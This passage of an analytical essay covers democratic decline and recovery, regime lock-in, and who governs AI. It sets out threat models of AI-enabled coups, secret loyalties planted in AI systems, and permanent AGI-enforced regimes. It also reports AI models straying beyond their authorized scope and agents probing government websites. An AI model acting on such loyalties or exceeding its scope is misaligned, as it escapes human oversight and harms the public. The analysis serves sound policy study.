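Hungary is a better test of whether decline reverses itself, because no foreign army was involved. Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in 2010, which gave it two thirds of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution alone. It redrew the electoral districts, filled the constitutional court with its own nominees and helped its allies buy much of the press. In April 2026 voters replaced him with Péter Magyar, a former insider who had broken with the party two years earlier.

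Hungarian voters took 16 years to remove Orbán. By then, the economy had stagnated, the European Union had withheld billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law, and the opposition had united behind one party. Germans never had the chance to vote Hitler out, because he banned the other parties within six months of taking office in 1933.

Winning an election is only part of restoring a democracy. In Poland, a coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated the governing Law and Justice party in 2023 and promised to restore independent courts. Two successive presidents allied with Law and Justice blocked much of the programme, and many of the judges the party had appointed stayed in their posts. Removing them by irregular means would weaken the rule of law that the new government wanted to repair.

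Researchers disagree about how well democracies in general recover from autocratization. Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers found that 52% of all episodes of autocratization since 1900 had turned into a recovery, and 73% of those in the past thirty years. Nine in ten of these recoveries brought democracy back to at least its earlier level. Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr replied in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that most of the recent recoveries had faded within about five years. These findings can both be true, because a country may often regain its democracy without removing whatever had weakened it, such as a divided society or a presidency with too much power.

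The correcting force used earlier closes half the gap in 14 years, so Hungary would regain about half of its lost ground on V-Dem's index by 2040. In 2027, V-Dem will publish the first scores that cover the new government. An early jump would not show that the recovery will last, since many of the recoveries that later faded also began well.

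## Whether a regime could become permanent

Hungarians took 16 years to vote Orbán out, but they never lost the means to do it. Although no known regime has proved permanent, some researchers fear that advanced AI could leave people with no way to change their government. They call this lock-in, meaning that institutions or values become practically impossible to change for a very long time.

### How regimes have ended

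Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded how more than 1,900 regimes ended between 1789 and 2016. They count any substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders as the end of a regime, which can include giving women the vote. By that count Peru has had 41 regimes and Sweden seven. Coups of all kinds were the most common ending. Changes that the rulers directed themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were also very common.

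A leader's natural death was the rarest way for a regime to end on Djuve and colleagues' list. But Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, found that the death of a dictator who has personally concentrated power is especially likely to cause a crisis. These findings are compatible because a death may start a struggle that ends in a coup, which Djuve and colleagues would then probably record as the main cause.

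| What ended the regime | Example | What a permanent regime would need |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler's death and a fight over the succession | Oliver Cromwell died in 1658, and his son lost power within a year | A ruler, or a set of goals, that does not die |
| Disloyal soldiers and officials | Troops in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to disperse in 1917, and the tsar abdicated | Enforcers who never change sides |
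| Revolt | Tunisians drove out Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in 2011, after 23 years | Police who can defeat any crowd |
| Foreign defeat | Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 | No rival strong enough to win |
| Changing beliefs | Franco's own parliament voted in 1976 to allow free elections | Leaders who never change their minds |

A ruler who wants permanence has to deal with all five. Suppose each has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime would then last about 20 years on average. If the ruler eliminated four of the five, the average would rise only to 100 years.

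A country can also remain an autocracy for centuries without any one regime lasting. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. The end of a dictatorship therefore often does not lead to more liberal institutions, though it creates another chance for them to develop.

### How AGI could preserve a regime

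*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, contains the most detailed argument that AGI could make a regime permanent. They argue that an institution that relied on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. They claim that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Computers can do this by storing several copies of them and correcting errors. Suppose a computer keeps 11 copies of a constitution. Each letter in each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a century, after which the computer restores the version found in most of the copies. A letter can change for good only if at least six copies of it are corrupted in the same century, which has about a one in two billion chance of happening. A constitution of 50,000 letters would have roughly a one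 in five chance of at least one letter changing in a million years. With 21 copies, the risk would be negligible.

Preserving the text of a regime's founding goals is not enough, because people can read the same words differently. The US Constitution has promised "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court decided in 1896 that this allowed segregated railway carriages and in 1954 that it forbade segregated schools. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could interpret goals much more consistently than people do. The founders could leave behind an AI system that understood what they wanted, or perhaps detailed digital copies of their minds. Later systems could consult these copies about cases the founders never imagined. If a system's judgement began to drift, the institution could replace it with an earlier version.

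The institution would also have to enforce its decisions. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and administrators, and unlike people they would not grow old, train successors with different opinions or feel sympathy for a crowd. They could also check one another for disloyalty. The institution could keep copies of everything in many places to survive earthquakes and other disasters.

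The argument makes two large assumptions. The first is that somebody has solved the alignment problem and so can make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. The second is that a single institution has what Finnveden and colleagues call "uncontested military and economic dominance". Without that dominance, a regime with perfectly loyal AI systems could still lose a war to a country that has more of them.

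### One authority and no rivals

The second assumption describes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

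Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few basic rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same fundamental values. If every society became liberal in the way Fukuyama hoped, and together they could suppress any challenge, the result might count as a singleton.

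A singleton would end selection between states, because selection requires states that differ. Bostrom lists several ways in which other countries now limit the damage from a bad government. They may overtake it economically or invade it. They may also take in its emigrants, provide inventions for its firms to adopt, and inspire its reformers by their success. None of this could happen if the bad government ruled everywhere, and Kant's argument that oppression weakens a ruler against his neighbours would no longer apply. A well-meaning singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce this danger, but it could later reverse that policy.

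Bostrom does not think a singleton would necessarily be bad. It could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop one country from using a technological lead to harm the rest. He thinks that life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human groups have grown from bands to city-states to nations and international organisations. That trend is less clear than it sounds, because the number of independent countries has risen steeply since 1945.

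He is more cautious about permanence. A singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control could prevent every internal challenge, but some technologies, such as encryption, could make it harder for a central authority to watch its subjects.

### How a small group could seize power

Dominance could begin with a coup in a country that leads the world in AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power because the group would need fewer people to cooperate.

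Coups have failed because people refused to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he gave up after four days. But in 1933 most German officials carried out Hitler's decrees, partly because the president had appointed him lawfully. The need for human helpers is therefore a real but unreliable protection.

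Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could let a few people take or hold power without the cooperation of many others. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. A developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would keep after an army or a ministry had adopted them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan, persuade or develop weapons faster than others could respond.

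In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and that civil servants who doubt that a surveillance programme is legal can question it or carry it out slowly. He contrasted these officials with AI, which developers could program for "complete obedience".

In the same interview, Davidson explained why outsiders might not notice the danger in time. People can see a company build data centres, and some American communities have already opposed them. But a company could also improve its algorithms on the computers it already has, and keep the best systems for its own research instead of selling them. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control an extremely powerful technology that almost nobody else knew about. Davidson told Gultasli there was perhaps a 50%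 chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, would happen within five years. Many forecasters expect slower progress.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. Davidson thinks crises might unfold about ten times faster than they do now, so a decision that takes a government a day would have the effect of a ten-day delay today. Voters might then accept a leader who can act without consulting anyone. He would prefer to speed up democratic decisions, for instance by having AI systems work out the terms of an arms agreement overnight for elected leaders to accept or reject.

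A successful coup would not by itself create a permanent regime. The new ruler would still grow old, and foreign governments might be strong enough to defeat him. The risk of lock-in is greatest if the coup takes place in a country far ahead of all others. Davidson thinks the United States could end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful AI systems.

### A model with permanent regimes

In the two-state model used earlier, democracies settle at two thirds of all regimes, though individual countries keep switching. Now suppose that regimes can also become permanent. Each year a democracy does so with a chance of 0.0005, and an autocracy with a chance of 0.002. If *D* is the share of changeable regimes that are democracies, and *s* is the yearly chance of becoming permanent, then

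liberal share of permanent regimes ≈ *D s*<sub>D</sub> / (*D s*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *D*) *s*<sub>A</sub>).

With *D* at two thirds, a country's chance of ending as a permanent democracy is 0.00033 / (0.00033 + 0.00067), or about one third. The exact figure is 34%, and it varies little with the starting point, from 35% for a country that starts as a democracy to 32% for one that starts as an autocracy.

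| Years since permanence became possible | Democracies that can still change | Autocracies that can still change | Permanent democracies | Permanent autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 61% | 29% | 3% | 6% |
| 700 | 34% | 16% | 17% | 33% |
| 2,000 | 9% | 5% | 30% | 56% |

Most regimes are democracies for about the first 700 years, but nearly two thirds of countries end up under permanent autocracy. This happens because an autocracy is four times as likely as a democracy to stop further change, which eventually outweighs the fact that democracies are twice as common while change is possible.

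The rates are invented, but there is a reason to expect autocracies to become permanent at a higher rate than liberal regimes. Liberal institutions exist partly to keep change possible. Elections remove governments, a free press lets critics win people over, and most constitutions allow amendments. A country can also lose its democracy through these processes. An autocrat wants to shut them all off and can do so without violating his own principles.

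The conclusion depends on how much the two rates differ and on what share of changeable regimes are democracies. If democracies became permanent at half the autocratic rate instead of a quarter, permanent democracies and permanent autocracies would be equally common. They would also be equally common at the original rates if 80% of changeable regimes were democracies.

A democracy could try to make its rules permanent while leaving its policies open to change, as Germany's eternity clause does on paper. AI might make such a rule more effective. Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and that several independent bodies have access to the most capable ones. Measures like these would make an elected government harder to overthrow without limiting what voters could choose. If such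 measures brought both rates to 0.001, two thirds of permanent regimes would be liberal.

The model treats countries separately, so it probably underestimates how quickly lock-in would happen. With 180 countries and these rates, a regime somewhere would become permanent about every five or six years. If the first one could dominate the others, it would determine every country's form of government within a decade or so, with only a one in three chance of being liberal. Critics of the lock-in argument focus on whether one regime could do that.

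### Has any institution ever been dominant?

Goldstein and Salib reply that Finnveden and colleagues assume the hardest part of their argument, namely that an institution would have uncontested military and economic dominance. No institution in history has had such dominance, so the main question is how one could gain it. Goldstein and Salib consider this a question about institutions more than about technology.

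The United States in 1945 supports their view. It had the world's largest economy and was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from developing its own, which took four years. But policing the whole world would have required an enormous army of American citizens, and a country with automated forces might not face that limit.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to create a dominant institution and give it the means to defend itself. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why people in a society with many competing groups would accept this. Such societies promise their members that no group will ever gain permanent control, and use elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to keep that promise.

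Finnveden and colleagues also consider a bargain in which groups with different values each get part of what they want, and AI systems with suitable goals enforce the terms. Goldstein and Salib answer that contracts, elections and laws already let people make commitments of varying strength and length, and that it is unclear why anyone would want a permanent one. One possible reason is the commitment problem. If two nuclear powers each expect the other to use AI to disarm them, an ordinary treaty may be useless because no court can enforce it. They might accept an unbreakable agreement as the only alternative to war.

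The reply is weakest against a coup, because plotters do not seek consent. They would have to defeat the courts, legislatures and rival agencies that Goldstein and Salib rely on, but the plotters' AI would be meant to do that. Goldstein and Salib also limit their claim to AGI that emerges in liberal democracies, and V-Dem currently classifies neither China nor the United States as one.

Goldstein and Salib add that locked-in values might do less harm than people fear. Markets can make selfish people better off without improving their morals, so a society whose values never changed could still become richer and better governed. That may be true if markets and elections continue, but it does not reassure us about a permanent regime that has abolished elections, because their argument from error correction depends on voters who can remove a bad government.

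### Would the machines obey?

Both coups and lock-in require AI enforcers that do what their masters want, and developers cannot yet guarantee this. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

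Having AI systems police one another might not solve the problem. The calculation about the 11 copies of a constitution assumed that the copies fail independently, but copies of one AI system have the same flaws. If most of the AI copies can fail together, adding more gives little protection.

A ruler could not fully trust an AI enforcer that goes beyond its instructions, but his subjects could not count on it to protect them in the way a soldier does when he refuses to fire on a crowd. People who seized power with AI might be in particular danger from it. They would have to trust their systems with a great deal, and could not easily recruit people to supervise the systems, because most people would oppose the coup.

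A permanent regime also needs far more reliable enforcers than a coup does. Plotters might need obedience for only a few weeks. If a regime's enforcers have a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that brings it down, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting a decade but only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.07%, and for a million years, to about 0.00007%. A model that strays from its scope in its developer's own tests falls far short of that standard, so the evidence from 2026 counts more heavily against permanence than against a coup.

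That evidence may not stay relevant for long. Ordinary customers also want AI that follows its instructions, so every developer has a commercial reason to solve the problem. The same techniques could make an automated police force obey even illegal orders, unless developers also train it to refuse them.

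## What such forecasts can say about who will govern AI

Rulers could rely on AI enforcers only if researchers learned to make the systems obey, and nobody knows whether or when that will happen. The philosopher Karl Popper thought history depends so much on discoveries like this that nobody can predict its course. If he was right, neither side of the dispute can know which institutions will govern AI.

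### Popper's argument against prophecy

Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that history moves towards a fixed end according to laws that social scientists can discover. He mainly had Marx in mind, but the argument also applies to later theories such as Fukuyama's and Wendt's. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the version Popper published in 1957. It begins with two premises and a conclusion:

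1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what scientists will discover.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper inferred that there can be no science of history like theoretical physics.

He argues for the second premise by saying that anyone who knew the content of a future discovery would already have made it. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation because he could not know how much farmers would later learn about producing food. McDonough adds that publishing a forecast can prevent it from coming true. Marx explained capitalism's weaknesses, so capitalists could read him and change their practices in time to avoid a revolution. Warnings that AI will undermine democracy could likewise prevent that outcome if enough people act on them.

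The second premise is less convincing when a forecast concerns how much a technology will improve rather than how it will work. Bullock and colleagues cite a study of language models that predicted average test scores to within about six percentage points when the computing power used in training grew tenfold. The researchers did not need to know how the larger models would reach their answers. But it is much harder to use a test score to predict what will happen to elections or police forces.

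Popper's first premise also allows some predictions, because new knowledge does not affect everything equally. For example, governments will almost certainly still collect taxes in 2050. Popper accepted this limit and said his argument applied only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. New knowledge will greatly affect who governs AI, so his argument applies to forecasts about it.

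### If labour loses its value

Popper argued against unconditional forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says he distinguished prophecies ("Y will happen") from conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen"). Most predictions in natural science are conditional. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system repeats its movements and almost nothing outside disturbs it. Human societies, by contrast, keep changing and are never isolated for long.

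Popper also accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. Unlike a scientific law, which holds everywhere, a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. The spread of democracy since 1800 is a trend in this sense.

Popper's argument does not rule out conditional claims such as "If human labour loses its value, rulers will have less reason to share power." Researchers can test such claims against the past. In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest notes that Peter Turchin, who led the study of military technology described earlier, uses predictions to test theories and not to prophesy. The claim about labour is hard to test, however, because no society has ever automated most of its work. The Gulf monarchies are the nearest case, but they were not democracies before they found oil.

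A conditional claim also becomes a forecast only when somebody estimates how likely the condition is. Suppose liberal institutions have a 50% chance of failing this century if labour loses its value, and a 10% chance if it does not. If *L* is the chance that labour loses its value, then

chance of failure = 0.5 × *L* + 0.1 × (1 − *L*).

A forecaster who puts *L* at 20% gets an 18% chance of failure, and one who puts it at 80% gets 42%, although they agree completely about politics. They disagree about what AI researchers will discover, which Popper thought nobody could predict. The conditional claim is still useful without a value for *L*. For example, a government that accepts the claim could give citizens shares in AI companies as a precaution.

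### Pessimists before 1989 and optimists after it

Past forecasts about democracy give some support to Popper's doubts. In 1983 the French journalist Jean-François Revel published *How Democracies Perish*, which argued that the West was losing to communism. Foreman quotes its suggestion that democracy might be "a brief parenthesis that is closing before our eyes". According to Time's *France*, Revel expected the contest to be decided before the end of the century. Communism lost within about eight years of the book's publication.

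Huntington's 1984 forecast was little better. *Rethinking Huntington's Third Wave* (2010), a hostile critique, quotes his judgement that the chance of democratic development in Eastern Europe was "virtually nil", and that democracy might have reached its limits in most of the world. In 1989 three other leading scholars, Juan Linz, Seymour Martin Lipset and Larry Diamond, left communist countries out of a large study of democratization because they saw little prospect of a transition there, but Poland held a partly free election in June of that year.

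The mood then turned optimistic. Democracies rose from about 28% of the world's countries in 1987 to over 60% in 2005, according to *Democracy’s Troubles Should Be No Surprise*. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair told the US Congress that ordinary people would choose democracy over dictatorship anywhere and at any time. *The Tide Underneath the ‘Third Wave’* predicted that rising incomes and education would more than offset any setbacks. Plattner (2024) recalls in *Getting Over the Third Wave* that most scholars of the period thought the long-established Western democracies were almost invulnerable.

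Some forecasters were more careful. By 1991 Huntington had counted two earlier waves of democracy, each followed by a partial reversal. The number of democracies rose to 29 and fell to 12, then rose to 36 and fell to 30. He wrote that social science offered no reliable way to predict how long the third wave would last, although Plattner also quotes his view that "time is on the side of democracy". Diamond (1997) pointed out that the share of countries that were liberal democracies was no larger than in 1991, and warned of a possible third reversal.

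Berman argues that the recent decline was predictable, because reversals had followed the democratic waves of 1848 and both world wars. But expecting a reversal at some point is a weak forecast. Diamond's warning, for example, came 15 years before the average country's score on V-Dem's index peaked.

Forecasters have often assumed that recent trends would continue. Huntington (1984), in *Will More Countries Become Democratic?*, described how scholars were optimistic in the 1950s, turned pessimistic after many new democracies broke down, and became hopeful again around 1980. Knowing this did not make his own forecast any more accurate. Today's pessimism also follows a decade or more of bad news, which is a reason to discount it a little. But these examples are famous mistakes, and people tend to forget dull, correct forecasts, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often experts are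 wrong.

### How accurate political experts are

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years measuring how accurately experts forecast political and economic events. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, gives the main results for 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen.

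Tetlock famously concluded that the experts did little better than a "dart-throwing chimp". But events they called sure things happened 73% of the time, so the experts knew something, though they were far too confident. In *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that using his work to justify ignoring experts was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

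Most of those questions resolved within five years, while theories about the future of liberal institutions look ahead for decades or centuries. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. The researchers chose national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons because both change slowly, which gives forecasters a better chance. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts up to 25 years ahead on some subjects, but nobody has shown that it does so for forms of government.

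There is little other evidence. A review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quoted in the forum post *How feasible is long range forecasting*, found that past forecasts of ten years or more were often too vague to check and rarely included probabilities. Fukuyama's forecast has both faults, and Wendt predicts a world state so far in the future that probably nobody alive today will be able to check his forecast.

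### Two centuries out of fifty

Since experts have such a poor record, a forecaster might ignore theories of democracy and use only the length of the trend. Ben Garfinkel tried this in his 2021 essay, which also discussed automation. He reasoned that states have existed for fifty centuries but democracy has been spreading for only two, and that a sensible person a thousand years ago would not have predicted its rise. He therefore estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, provided that people and states still exist.

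He also compared democracy with other social trends. Self-government spread among the Greek cities for a couple of centuries and then faded. Witch-hunting increased sharply in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. But Christianity and Islam have lasted much longer without a reversal, and Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years.

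A rule that the American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 turns this kind of reasoning into a number. Suppose we come across something at a random moment in its life. If it is 200 years old, it will last another 1,000 years only if we have arrived in the first sixth of its life, and the chance of that is one in six. In general,

chance of lasting another *F* years = age / (age + *F*).

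For the democratic trend, this gives 200 / 1,200, or about 17%. The implied 83% chance that the trend ends sooner is close to Garfinkel's four in five, but the estimate depends heavily on what we measure.

| What we measure | Approximate age in years | Chance of lasting another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The decline in the average country's democracy score since 2012 | 14 | 1% |
| The modern democratic trend | 200 | 17% |
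| The English, later British, Parliament | 760 | 43% |
| Christianity | 2,000 | 67% |
| The state | 5,000 | 83% |

Someone who thinks of democracy as a recent fashion will use the second row, while someone who sees it as the latest stage of a long tradition of representative government could use the third and get a chance two and a half times as high. Gott's formula gives no way to decide which of them is right. The trend could also end without democracy ending, since democracy would stop spreading if every country had it.

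Gott's rule also assumes that we are looking at a random moment in democracy's lifespan. But people are asking about democracy's survival now because AI is advancing quickly and many democracies are in trouble. And the rule ignores everything except age, so it leaves out evidence that could improve the forecast.

A reader of Garfinkel's essay objected that nobody knows how often trends that have lasted two centuries continue for much longer. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database that could answer this, and suggested listing every trend that historians mention for a few well-documented places and periods. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which did not. He warned that short-lived trends often leave few records, so such a list would probably make trends look more durable than they are.

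### Which comes first?

Gott's rule gives the democratic trend a 95% chance of continuing for another ten years. Those ten years may matter more for who governs AI than the following thousand, because many forecasters expect very capable systems within that time.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely, partly because they define it differently. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), from the AI Futures Project, put the automation of AI research a few years away. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the typical forecast on the site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that the median expert forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.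 The institute set a high bar, requiring AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is underestimating progress.

Political systems usually change more slowly. At the first set of rates in the two-state model, the gap between the world's current and long-run shares of democracies shrinks by about 9% in three years and by about half by 2050. So if AGI arrives in 2029, today's institutions will matter far more than any tendency towards different ones. If it arrives in 2050, the tendency will have had some effect, but many countries will still be far from the institutions it favours.

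Political change can be much faster than these averages, as it was in Eastern Europe in 1989. AI's effects on government may also lag behind its abilities. A government that takes years to start using an AI system will not replace its civil service in the month AGI arrives. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that tested a system for detecting fraud. Inspectors confirmed that the system had correctly identified firms that did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

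The timing argument also has to explain why today's institutions would still matter afterwards. One possible explanation is lock-in. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, suggest a less extreme one. They draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a critical juncture, a shock that turns small differences between societies into large ones. The Black Death, for example, killed 30% to 50% of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce. Workers in Western Europe used this to win higher pay, which weakened feudalism. Lords in Eastern Europe had slightly more power to hold wages down, and serfdom there became harsher.

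Nagar and Eaves expect AI to push institutions apart in a similar way, especially if it advances quickly and stays concentrated in a few countries. Law changes slowly, access to chips and the internet is very unequal, and governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates saw it as an opportunity and appointed the world's first AI minister, while Britain worried about its dangers and set up an institute to test it. If AI advances more slowly and spreads widely, they expect governments to have time to copy one another, so their institutions would differ less.

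Their modern examples concern agencies and regulations, and a country can create an AI ministry without changing how it chooses its rulers. The plague is also an imperfect precedent, because it made workers scarce, whereas AI may make them less necessary. But the argument shows that the same shock can have opposite political effects in different places, which is a reason to doubt that a technology will push all societies the same way.

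### Companies, not countries

Theories of convergence explain the institutions of states, but private companies build the most advanced AI. The United States and China together have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputing power, according to Nagar and Eaves, and a few firms in each country train the leading models. V-Dem's average across 179 countries is therefore weak evidence of who controls AI. The internal rules of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may affect how AI is governed more than most countries' constitutions do.

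Bullock and colleagues distinguish politics, which settles who decides and who makes the rules, from administration, which carries out the decisions. In late 2026 companies did much of both for advanced AI. Citizens do not elect the people who control OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, a trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can choose most of its board, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta.

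Companies also wrote the safety policies and decided when to follow or change them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, OpenAI paused training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). OpenAI itself will decide when the safeguards are good enough to resume.

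The US government has so far relied mainly on persuasion. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* described as self-policing. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026) reported that Jay Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". An official told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, is also investigating the AI industry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, September 2026).

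Some laws do bind the developers. California has required the largest ones to publish their safety policies since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. But the European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

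China's government faces fewer legal limits than the U.S. government on what it can demand from companies. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (July 2026) reported that two of the country's largest technology firms were withdrawing a product before new rules took effect. Strong government control of AI therefore need not be liberal. Cooperation between the two countries has gone little further than talks. According to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026), they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November.

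### What the theories predict about these arrangements

Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition predicts that a developer or government will find it hard to hold back while its rivals continue, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for dropping its promise. OpenAI's pauses fit the theory less well, since it stopped some of its most valuable work while its competitors were free to carry on. But a pause of weeks does not refute a theory about centuries of competition, and a company whose agents have attacked other organisations may have commercial and legal reasons to stop.

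If Kerr is right that similar technology creates similar needs, we would expect the United States, Europe and China to adopt similar controls, such as tests before release and reports of serious incidents. There are early signs of this, including the planned incident channel. But governments could share testing methods, as they once shared gunpowder, without becoming politically alike.

If Fukuyama is right that people want recognition, they will resent having no say over a technology that changes their lives, and will demand one. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, those in control will concede a say only if refusing would leave them worse off. For now, AI companies depend on investors, skilled engineers, customers, electricity and building permits, so many people have some leverage over them. A company whose AI did its engineering could ignore its engineers, but it would still need land and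 electricity, which governments can refuse.

None of these theories determines whether companies or governments should control AI in a liberal country, because liberal institutions allow both. Norway's government owns most of the country's largest oil company, while private firms produce most of the oil in Texas, and voters in both places can change the rules. It matters more whether an elected government can order an AI company to stop training a dangerous model and enforce that order. The White House accord does not give the US government that power, but Congress could grant it by law.
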